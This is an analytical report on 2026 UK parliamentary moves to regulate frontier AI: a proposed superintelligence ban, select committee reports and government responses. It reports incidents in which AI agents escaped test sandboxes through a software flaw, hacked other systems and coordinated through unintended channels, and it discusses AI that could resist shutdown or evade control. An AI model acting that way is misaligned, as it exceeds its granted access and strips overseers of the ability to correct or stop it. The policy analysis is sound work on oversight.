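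*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, complaining that Britain is "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". To her, success would mean both serious investment in British AI and official recognition of superintelligence as a threat, "with guardrails put in place". A government could do both, but a British company that caught up with the leading American ones would also need restraining.

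Goldsmith, whose ministerial work included international environmental policy, told journalists that senior people in the industry were raising the alarm while governments let the companies carry on with virtually no regulation. The Bishop of Oxford said the government did not seem to have adopted a precautionary principle, under which it would act on a serious risk before the proof was complete.

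### The minister who changed position

Camrose is probably the campaign's most useful supporter, because he was the first minister for AI, from March 2023 to July 2024, and opposed Lord Holmes's bill while minister. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*, which calls him Jonathan Berry, reports that he now wants explicit regulation of AI systems that pose existential risks. Developers would have to provide off-switches and ways to retrain a system, and accept independent oversight.

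This is less of a reversal than it sounds, since as a minister he objected mainly to legislating so soon. He has changed his view of the timing, and he may also be freer to express it now.

### Culture, children and the manifesto

Other supporters came to frontier AI through earlier disputes with technology companies. Kidron campaigned for years for rules to protect children online, then led the fight over copyright in the data bill. Viscount Colville is a former television producer, and Lord Berkeley of Knighton is a composer. Benjamin, who signed the September letter, became famous as a children's television presenter. These members had already seen ministers hesitate to put duties on large technology firms, so they could find the statement reasonable without a theory of superintelligence.

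The signatories do not agree on what a law should contain. Whittingdale, a former culture secretary, opposed compulsory licensing of creative works. He and Kidron could sign the same statement because it does not mention copyright.

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the Superintelligence Bill, used his LabourList article to urge the government to honour its manifesto promise. He put the delay down to "competing priorities", a mild criticism of ministers from his own party. By July 2026 his tone was more urgent. In PoliticsHome, he quoted Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientist, who had said that the best plan was not to build superintelligence yet. Irving's view carries weight because ministers rely on AISI to judge the risk.

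Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was among the earliest names on the list, and his three party colleagues in the Commons all signed too.

### What a signature costs

lgonza and the co-author classify ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, the same grade they give to the Zero Hour climate campaign. That seems too generous. Zero Hour asked members to support a particular bill, and ControlAI's statement does not. An opposition member risked very little by signing it.

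Labour MPs could point to the manifesto, but party managers might still see signing as criticism. Dodds had resigned as a minister in February 2025 over cuts to overseas aid, and Hunt also left the government that year, so neither had a government job to lose by the time ControlAI's list reached 120 names. Four other Labour signatories, McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Neil Duncan-Jordan and Brian Leishman, had lost the party whip for a time since the election after rebelling on other subjects. Only ten of the 25 Labour signatories first entered the Commons in 2024, compared with more than half of all Labour MPs. New MPs may have been more worried about their prospects, or ControlAI may have reached fewer of them.

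## The Superintelligence Bill and the letter to Andy Burnham

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) repeatedly escaped from tests and broke into other people's computers. On 4 September the Commons science committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test limits in July (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later Narayan told Parliament about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). One agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment. Elsewhere, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels their operators never intended. Staff at the laboratories were also speaking out. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill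 everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned and said the companies were "gambling with our lives".

### Sobel's speech

Alex Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Bill under the Ten Minute Rule on Tuesday 8 September, the day after Narayan's statement. He had announced it in July. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion after Treasury questions, an urgent question on the Falkland Islands, and ministerial statements on Israel-Palestine and online safety, so many of the MPs who came for Question Time may have left before he spoke.

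Sobel told the House that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", as Pinsent Masons reported. He praised AI's benefits for science, medicine and British prosperity, but said superintelligence was different because it would not be a tool and could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. If a company built it in Britain, he said, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command".

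Sobel also told colleagues that "we need to take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. He presented a ban as a matter of sovereignty and national security, which might appeal to MPs who dislike regulating business.

### Which text is the bill?

ControlAI published a full draft the day before the speech, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Pinsent Masons treated this draft as the content of Sobel's bill. The stated purpose of the bill Sobel introduced, as Stan quotes it, is to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". The draft's long title (the opening sentence, which sets out a bill's scope) uses almost identical words and adds "monitoring and control powers". The draft also has a slightly different short title, the Artificial Superintelligence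 Security Bill.

Bills at this stage may have no full text, according to Parallel Parliament, and it is unclear whether Parliament has printed one for this bill. ControlAI's draft is still the best guide to what Sobel wants, but he could change it before any second reading.

### Who could go to prison

The draft bill would ban superintelligence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The ban would bind the Crown, so a government laboratory could not build such a system either.

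ControlAI's text extends liability well beyond chief executives. A person who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, also counts as having committed it. A junior engineer could escape conviction only by proving that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would have to consider seniority when sentencing.

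A court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and supporting hardware, and order the destruction of anything not needed as evidence. The home secretary would have to set up a whistleblowing scheme within six months to give some protection to staff who reported an offence. A separate scheme would encourage laboratories to report accidents.

Under the draft bill, a company that refused access to the home secretary's inspectors without a reasonable excuse would commit a crime. When inspectors tested an AI system, they could forbid the developer to watch or record the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. AISI, by contrast, cannot insist on access. On 9 September Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham in the Commons about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

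A suspension notice would let the home secretary order a company to stop an activity if they reasonably believed that the activity was likely to break the law and that continuing it might contribute to superintelligence. Unlike an emergency direction, a suspension notice has no maximum length. The draft provides no appeal to a tribunal, so the company would have to challenge the notice through judicial review.

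Some provisions need redrafting. The penalty for ignoring the required safety precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which requires the home secretary to keep an assessment up to date, instead of subsection 13(9), which contains the offence. The whistleblowers' immunity covers only offences in the part of the bill on enforcement, but the ban on superintelligence is in a different part. A committee could easily correct both mistakes. They matter mostly as a reminder that Parliament has not scrutinised the bill line by line, although it includes life sentences.

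### Could a developer know in advance?

The draft defines superintelligence by the damage a system could do by overcoming or evading the state, not by its intelligence. A system that outperformed every human scientist but could not overcome or evade the state would fall outside the definition, although most people would call it superintelligent.

The definition also does not require the system to act on its own, although the bill is aimed at machines that escape human control. If foreign spies used a British company's model to break into police networks, with people choosing the targets and directing each step, a prosecutor could argue that the model qualifies because it "can cause serious damage" by getting round the police.

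Sobel's earlier amendment on shutting down data centres defines the term differently, and so does the American bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled two weeks after his speech. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) is the source for the American wording.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | Main difficulty |
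|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft bill | AI that can seriously damage UK security by overcoming or evading the state | The answer depends on how good the state's defences are |
| Sobel's amendment, March 2026 (ControlAI) | AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability | Nobody has an agreed test for upending international stability |
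| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | "Human cognitive ability" could mean an average person's or the best expert's |

A London company about to train a new model could not confidently apply the draft's definition. It would not know exactly what the model could do until after training, and even then it could not test the model against the real defences of the army or the intelligence services, which are secret. An unchanged model could also come to meet the definition if the police let their computer security weaken.

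A court could easily classify a system that had already disabled a police force. But most prosecutions would have to come before any such harm to be useful, so a jury would have to decide what a system might have been able to do.

The draft does not rely on the definition alone, apparently in anticipation of this problem. It also restricts what it calls precursors, which include hacking and manipulation skills and the automation of AI research. A developer is reckless if its work carried a substantial risk of helping to bring about superintelligence and the developer either ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have stopped. The court must presume a substantial risk if the work is connected with a "material improvement" in one of the listed skills.

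An improvement is material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's ability. Almost any new frontier model would probably be materially better at hacking. According to AISI research that Narayan cited in his statement, the hacking tasks that leading models can reliably finish have become twice as long every five months since late 2024. A company that trained a competitive model in London would therefore start any trial with half of the recklessness test already met, and the dispute would be over whether it had behaved reasonably.

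The home secretary would have to make regulations on the precautions developers must take, which could include evaluation methods and thresholds. Under the draft, meeting or missing a threshold would not be conclusive evidence. A developer that broke the regulations would be presumed reckless unless it had evidence to the contrary, but complying with them would not guarantee protection from prosecution. Only precautions that prevent a superintelligence from being built would count, not those designed to contain one afterwards.

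Some of the required precautions would be hard to take without holding back useful products. Developers would have to filter training data, avoid rewarding a model for hacking, and manage other abilities, such as programming, that might carry over into hacking.

A criminal law can be vague and still work. British courts convict people of dangerous driving by comparing them with a competent and careful driver, without a list of forbidden manoeuvres. But jurors know what careful driving looks like, and there is no settled practice for how a careful developer avoids superintelligence. A fixed limit on computing power would be much clearer, but it could quickly go out of date, and developers could stay below it by training more efficiently. If Parliament wanted a ban that companies could follow, it would probably need to base the law on the tests for dangerous skills and make passing them a defence.

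The draft would come into force three months after becoming law, but the precursor rules would have no effect until the home secretary made regulations specifying the skills. The home secretary "must" make these regulations, but there is no deadline. A government that disliked the law could exploit this weakness, which Lord Holmes's bill also had.

### What the letter asked for

The government had rejected the bill by the afternoon of Sobel's speech. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government said a ban was not the "right approach" but left open narrower action on national security risks. Ministers tabled the AI clause to the Cyber Bill the following month.

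In their letter of 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked Burnham to change his mind and support the bill. They also asked him to seek an international agreement when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Stan reports that they wanted him to build "a coalition of the willing to tackle this national and international security threat". ControlAI published the letter.

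Burnham could seek a treaty without first banning anything at home, and the government has taken roughly that course. It repeated that it did not support the bill, but Burnham has made AI a priority for the G20.

He gave his fullest account to a committee of MPs on 30 November. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham said he had received a letter from AISI the day before. The institute told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

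Burnham then set out four principles for international discussion:

- People must be able to control AI at every level, see when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers must be open about what they know of the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- Governments should seek the greatest benefit from AI and keep powerful models in the hands of "good actors".

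He called them the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and said Britain would take them to the G20 handover in Miami. He had talked directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and said some people in the industry thought governments needed to intervene.

This gives the signatories some of what they wanted. The prime minister now talks about loss of control much as they do and is prepared to devote his G20 year to it. But he proposed no prohibition, and his fourth principle conflicts with their main argument. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent system would not be "a weapon a country could possess and wield". If Sobel is right, putting such a system in the hands of good actors would not make it safe.

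Narayan's public tone also changed over the autumn. On 1 October he wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). Two months later, after Burnham's appearance, he suggested that he was worried about the possibility of human extinction, according to Lynch's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* (2026).

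### The second reading on 13 November

Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November, behind at least four other private members' bills. UK Parliament's list for the day begins with bills on housing and planning, cancer strategy, health in coastal communities and gambling, the first three of which came from Liberal Democrats.

MPs do not appear to have debated Sobel's bill that day. The following week, Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake described his own forthcoming debate as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, which would have been wrong if MPs had just debated a ban on superintelligence.

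Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows what can happen to bills that the House does not reach. MPs shouted "Object" to bills on building work, multi-storey car parks and animal shelters. Each bill then received a new date, which usually leads to another objection. It is unclear whether MPs also objected to Sobel's bill or whether he chose not to move it. On 27 November, another Friday for private members' bills, UK Parliament's list opened with bills on abusive lawsuits, the labelling of ceramics and hospice funding.

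Even if debate had started, the letter's signatories could not have forced a vote on the bill by themselves, because a closure motion needs the support of 100 MPs and the letter had fewer than 80 signatories across both Houses.

### Ben Lake's debate

Lake also tried another way to get the subject discussed. Earlier in 2026 the Backbench Business Committee, which allocates time for backbenchers' debates, had approved a Westminster Hall debate on the risks of advanced AI, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

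*Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported on 26 October that Lake would speak that evening. He wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems, restrictions on developing superintelligence, and an international agreement. The debate was apparently postponed, since Lake described the 19 November debate as the first of its kind in the chamber. The reason for the delay is not known.

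On the morning of the November date, a Thursday, Davies (2026) set out Lake's plans in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake's demands were much the same as in October, though he now spoke of "runaway machine intelligence" as well as advanced AI. He planned to ask the government to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation on regulating such systems. Burnham had already called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker cooperation, and Lake wanted him to go further.

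Lake argued that companies were racing to build autonomous systems while regulation failed to keep up. He cited reports of AI hacking companies and breaching government systems, and an engineer who had recently left Anthropic and warned of an existential threat within the decade.

Lake's requests were easier for a cautious MP to support than Sobel's bill, because "restrict" could mean a ban, a licence or a limit on particular experiments, and Lake was not asking colleagues to approve life sentences. The government's broader position had not changed by 30 November, when Burnham offered principles and talks but no bill to ban superintelligence.

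### Would a ban in one country help?

The government's most practical objection is that ordinary security could have stopped the summer's incidents. Narayan told Parliament that existing best practice and proper monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents", which all arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some developers had misconfigured their test environments or set impossible tasks. On this view, Britain needs better guidance, stronger cyber defences and more work at AISI. He cited £115 million for two new programmes, on AI biosecurity and on responding to incidents involving AI agents.

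This is a good argument against the claim that the incidents prove superintelligence has arrived. But some of the world's best-resourced laboratories, and the government's testing institute, had failed to follow the practices Narayan described. He also accepted that the public could face a significant risk if AI capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling them. AISI's November letter made that possibility harder to dismiss.

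Sobel draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He thinks that if developers cannot contain today's agents, they should not build systems more capable than their own safety engineers. This argument depends on future systems being different in kind, since better containment might otherwise be enough. If superintelligence is unachievable, a ban on it alone would do no harm. But ControlAI's draft would also restrict work towards superintelligence, which is already under way.

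One purpose of the draft bill is to slow automated AI research, which is also where its economic cost would be greatest. The draft's offence covers systems that work with "material autonomy", meaning that no person approved the goals and methods before each important stage. AISI has told Burnham that companies are already using AI to build their next models. A London laboratory could comply by having people approve each stage, but it would lose some of the speed that makes automation attractive.

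The day after Sobel's speech, Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD to ask for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence". He said this should not be a ban on innovation. Sobel and Jones both want binding international rules, but Jones assumes that somebody could learn to develop superintelligence safely. A government with an AI industry would find it easier to accept a treaty that let development continue under supervision, but such a treaty would be useless if Sobel is right that nobody could control the result.

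In LabourList, Sobel had answered the worry that regulation would harm growth by arguing that Britain needs "the right kind of growth" and cannot safely get it from AI without rules for the most advanced systems. This argument is more convincing for safety rules in general than for a ban. A hospital might buy more AI products if it trusted the testing behind them, but a ban on superintelligence, which does not exist, would do little to increase that trust.

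The hardest objection to answer is that companies could respond to a British ban by moving staff abroad, since the draft would not punish work done wholly outside the UK. The world would then be no safer, and Britain would have fewer experts. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could tackle them alone.

The ban would still have some effect. The draft covers a project if a substantial part of its technical or organisational work takes place in the UK, even if the computers are overseas. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so it could not avoid the law just by training its models in an American data centre. It would also have to move much of its research, and many researchers might not want to go.

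Sobel concedes that his bill might not produce an international agreement by itself. He says it would force the government to face the threat, and he sees Britain's record, from the Bletchley summit to AISI, as a reason for other countries to listen. Besides seeking a worldwide ban, the home secretary would have to report on progress every year and prepare emergency plans in case anyone in the world built superintelligence. The government would have to rehearse those plans every six months. These duties would be useful even if no other country passed a ban, and ministers could take on most of them without one.

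An agreement without the United States would leave out the companies that matter most. Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence there and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, but Cappelletti gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Britain could still use its G20 year to seek something smaller, such as shared rules on reporting incidents. Burnham's second principle already suggests such rules, and they would not require governments to agree on what superintelligence is.

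## Select committees call for an AI law

In the autumn of 2026 two select committees, each with Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, also called for new legal duties on AI developers. ControlAI's supporters had often signed its short statement after a single 45-minute briefing, but the committees had between them questioned AI companies, regulators, former laboratory staff and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Ministers therefore could not easily dismiss the committees' conclusions as the work of one campaign group.

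### The science committee's reports of 2023 and 2024

Three years earlier, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (House of Commons, 2023), had urged Rishi Sunak's government to include a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, but the speech contained none. The committee then asked Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, whether to expect one during the session. She answered "No" and said that Britain was investing more than any other nation in AI safety, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

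The final report came out in May 2024, just after Sunak called the general election. AISI was then about six months old, and according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, some developers had not let it test their models before release. This broke the agreement they had made at Bletchley. The committee asked the next government to name the companies responsible. Naming a company might embarrass it but would not give AISI access to its model.

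Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, wanted more emphasis on testing what models produce, because their inner workings can be too opaque to reveal a bias. Wired-Gov reports that the committee also thought regulators had too little money for the task, particularly compared with the leading developers' UK revenues. *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a law firm's commentary, concluded that the committee saw the government's reliance on existing regulators as unravelling. The regulators had told the committee that they were well placed to cope.

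The response was left to Labour. In November 2024, Peter Kyle promised to make the testing agreements legally binding, which went further than naming the companies that refused, but he never introduced a bill to do so.

### What the human rights committee found

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has six MPs and six peers. Six members are Labour, three are Conservatives, two are Liberal Democrats and one is a crossbencher. Its chair, Alex Sobel, is the sponsor of the Superintelligence Bill. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, and its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. Narayan told the committee that Britain could capture the opportunity of AI only if people trusted it enough to adopt it, according to UK Parliament's transcript.

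The committee agreed its report on 9 September 2026, at a meeting attended by ten members and chaired by the crossbencher Lord Alton, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). The inquiry was more than a year old by then, and very little of the report is about superintelligence. Both facts count against seeing the report as part of Sobel's campaign, even though he had introduced his own bill the day before.

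The committee concluded that existing law protects people poorly because it mostly covers the use of AI systems rather than their design. For example, an employer might buy software that wrongly flags a worker for disciplinary action, one of the harms the committee heard about. The worker may never learn that software was involved. If they do and complain, the employer must answer for a system it did not build and may not understand. The committee says large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to such customers.

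Witnesses also described AI that creates sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and scans faces in public without consent. Many regulators deal with parts of the problem, but no body coordinates them. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of the report, adds that regulators cannot test a system before its release or block one that poses an unacceptable risk. AISI has no statutory power either.

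### The bill the human rights committee wants

The committee's main recommendation, out of 20, is a dedicated AI bill. The bill would set out broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which are quicker to update than an Act. It would also give full effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that the UK has signed but not ratified.

Duties would increase with risk. Tools for shopping or planning a party would face light requirements, while systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them. Organisations that use AI in ways that significantly affect people would have to tell them so and explain what the AI is for. An employer could not comply just by having a manager click "approve" on the machine's decision, because the committee does not regard a person's mere presence as meaningful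 human involvement.

Everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to carry out due diligence, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. For the disciplinary software, this would include the company that trained the underlying model, the firm that adapted it for employers, and the employer. The committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for defining these duties.

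A single independent regulator would hear the public's concerns, monitor risks, write codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. Rijo reports that it could also take systems off the market. Lord Holmes's AI Authority, by contrast, could not have heard the rejected job applicant's complaint or ordered a company to withdraw a model.

Frontier AI takes up a small part of the report. The section on AISI fills about two of the roughly 70 pages before the conclusions, and the section on prohibitions about one. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had nevertheless asked about extreme risks. When it took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who has written a book on superintelligence, members heard Stephen Hawking's warning that AI might redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans.

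One recommendation goes almost as far as Sobel's bill. The committee would ban companies from developing or supplying very powerful AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including through "the capacity to evade effective human control". Its examples are superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The government would consult the public on the precise list of banned practices. When the committee announced its report, it mentioned possible bans on subliminal techniques and on misuse of profiling and biometric data, but not the ban on superintelligence.

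A developer could not be sure in advance whether this ban applied to its model, as with the ban in ControlAI's draft. The committee leaves that problem to the consultation and to whoever drafts the bill.

### Byrne's exchange with Narayan

The Commons committees had meanwhile begun asking Narayan directly about frontier developers. Dame Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, asked in her letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, or whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements". She asked for an answer by 18 September.

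Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to AI regulation. Byrne had questioned Narayan in July about different approaches to AI, during the session recorded in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

In his reply of 23 September, Narayan (2026) confirmed that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week. He had published an article in the Times, and enclosed a copy as a statement of the government's approach. He said ministers were examining how institutions and regulation needed to respond to the technology, and were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". This neither promised nor ruled out a frontier AI bill. Narayan did not mention the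 human rights committee's report, published nine days earlier.

Byrne held a hearing on 13 October, where former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. His committee then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. AISI and senior officials appeared last. The next day, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), Byrne said that AI companies must not have the freedom "to unleash dangers they cannot control".

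### The business committee's ten gaps

Byrne's committee agreed its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), four weeks after the hearing and published it on 18 November. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It calculates from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely enough for this to happen unless they trust it, and that the recent escapes have damaged their trust.

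The committee identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety and makes recommendations on each. The first is that Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or how much risk is too much. Each company sets its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments. The committee says the government should make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Agreement will be hard to reach because experts dispute what the risks are and how likely they are, as the House of Commons Library's *AI safety* (2026) explains.

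The second gap is access to models. AISI assessed Anthropic's Mythos but reportedly did not get access to a later model from the company, so a developer that cooperates on one model may not cooperate on the next. Closing this gap would require a statutory power to demand access.

Third, nobody has to verify developers' safety claims independently. Byrne later complained to Andy Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an evaluator's published work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne's transcript of 30 November). A company can have good reasons to keep security details private, but an inspector legally bound to confidentiality could still see them.

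The fourth gap concerns how companies train models, use them internally and contain them. The summer's incidents arose in testing or development, so a law that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered them. Nor would it cover the risks of companies using unreleased AI to build their next models.

The fifth gap is that developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release. Sixty parliamentarians alleged that Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without timely safety information. If it did, it broke a public commitment, but no British law required it to produce such evidence.

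The sixth is the lack of mandatory incident reporting. Onwurah had asked Narayan in September what reporting requirements applied to events like the Hugging Face hack. If developers had to report failures promptly, AISI could warn other laboratories before they made the same mistake. The law would need to set a threshold for seriousness, or AISI might receive a report every time a model misbehaved in a routine test.

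The seventh gap, and probably the most serious, is that officials have no power to restrict or halt deployment. If they found a dangerous flaw, they could only ask the developer to wait. But a mistaken order to stop could cost a company a great deal, so a law would need to specify the grounds for an order and allow a quick appeal, which ControlAI's draft does not.

The eighth gap is weak safeguards for irreversible releases. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies, so a power to stop deployment would come too late. The committee is particularly concerned about Chinese developers, whose cheap open-weight models could become widespread in the British economy. Most of these companies are beyond the reach of British law, so a domestic rule would have little effect on them.

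The ninth is liability and redress. If an AI agent breaks into a small firm's computers, the firm may not know whether to claim against the developer, the business that gave the agent its task, or both. Clearer liability rules would help the victim and give developers a financial reason to be careful. Liability would work poorly for a catastrophe, because the damage could easily exceed what any company could pay.

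The tenth gap is weak protection for whistleblowers. The committee had just heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, but current employees often know more about a laboratory's latest models and have more to lose by speaking. Their evidence would also help a regulator check whether companies were reporting incidents honestly.

### Five approaches, and who would enforce them

The committee does not think that one type of law would be enough. It suggests that five may be necessary:

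- targeted laws and regulations to deal with known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- digital rights that give people protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
- international cooperation and a convention on AI safety

There is a good case for combining them. Targeted rules can be precise about dangers already understood, such as help with making weapons, but will not cover every new one. A general duty to prevent harm could cover unforeseen dangers, although developers would need guidance on what it required. Digital rights would mostly help people after a system had treated them badly. Criminal penalties might deter a person from using a model to attack a hospital's computers, but not an AI agent that attacked them on its own initiative. A convention could reach foreign developers if their governments joined and enforced it.

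The committee asks the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. Without one, a developer could face overlapping duties to several departments. However, ministers could use the strategy as an excuse for delay by insisting on finishing it before introducing any of the laws.

The committee stresses that AISI "is not a regulator". It wants to protect the institute's voluntary cooperation with companies and its access to talented staff, which is a reason to give enforcement powers to a separate body. Developers may speak more openly to scientists who cannot fine them. But the separation would be hard to maintain. A new regulator would compete with AISI for the same few experts or depend on its findings, and companies would become more guarded if they knew AISI was passing those findings to the regulator.

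### If a developer withholds a model

The table covers a hypothetical case in which an American company plans to launch a model in Britain next month and refuses to let AISI test it. It excludes the AI clause that ministers have proposed. The right-hand column shows what would happen if Parliament created enforceable powers to close the gaps the committee identified.

| Stage | What the state can do now | What it could do if Parliament closed the gaps |
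|---|---|---|
| The company refuses access | Ask again, or criticise it publicly | Demand the model and penalise a refusal |
| The company says the model is safe | Read whatever it chooses to publish | Require evidence and have independent experts check it |
| Tests reveal a serious danger | Warn the company and ask it to wait | Restrict or halt the British launch |
| The model causes an incident | Ask the company for information | Require a prompt report |
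| The company publishes the weights | Help people defend themselves | Insist on safeguards beforehand, if the company is within reach |

Ministers have defended the present position. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan answered on Westminster Brief that regulation should apply to the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", and that AISI's role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. But if a developer withholds its model, AISI loses some of that evidence when it would be most useful.

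The effectiveness of the new powers would depend on how much a company wanted British customers. It could launch everywhere except Britain. British businesses would then lose a useful product and still be exposed to attacks by people using it abroad. A large company would probably hand over the model rather than give up the British market, especially if the tests were quick and protected its secrets. A smaller developer with few British customers might well leave.

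### How the two designs differ

| | Human rights committee | Business committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Harm to people's rights | Frontier AI advancing faster than people can manage its risks |
| Who would have duties | Everyone in the supply chain, according to role | Mainly developers |
| Before release | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Access to models and evidence of safety |
| Superintelligence | A ban if it risks very serious harm | No ban among the ten gaps or five approaches |
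| Form of the law | One dedicated bill | Several measures under a common strategy |

Under the human rights committee's plan, the American company in the example would need permission to launch its model if it counted as high-risk, so the company would have to act before the state did. But people could use a general-purpose model to plan a holiday or a cyber attack, so the regulator would have to decide whether to judge it by its likely uses or its most dangerous ones. The business committee avoids part of this problem by concentrating on the developer and the model.

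The business committee's approach is the better basis for a frontier AI law. It deals with containment, access and open weights separately, and it takes account of the summer's incidents, which happened after the human rights committee finished taking evidence. The human rights committee's approach would do more for people already being treated unfairly by AI. But its single regulator would have to oversee everything from recruitment software to a possible superintelligence, and urgent complaints about existing products could easily leave little time for work on rarer dangers.

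Neither committee mentions any dissent in its report summary, but the members may not have been unanimous, since committees record votes on drafts in their formal minutes. Labour members made up half of one committee and a majority of the other, so ministers heard these criticisms from their own side as well as from the opposition.

### The government's response

The human rights committee gave the government the usual two months, until 14 November, to respond. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The campaign group joined other organisations and experts in writing to Burnham and Narayan about the government's "continued failure" to regulate AI on the basis of human rights.

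Byrne got a friendlier response when he questioned Burnham, the prime minister, on 30 November. Byrne said Burnham's four principles for international talks on AI echoed much of the committee's report. Burnham's call for developers to report incidents quickly corresponds to the sixth gap, and his call for independent checks corresponds to the third. He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

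None of the four principles commits ministers to legislation, and companies could agree to all of them voluntarily. The principles also do not mention liability or whistleblowers. The government's formal reply to the business committee is due around 18 January 2027.

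## The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 19 October 2026, a month before the business committee published its ten gaps, ministers tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, then in the Lords, to deal with AI risks. The amendment would fill part of some of those gaps. This is the closest any of the three governments has come to gaining legal powers over the companies that build frontier models. It appears to cover those companies only as suppliers to essential services such as electricity and water.

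### What the Cyber Bill regulates

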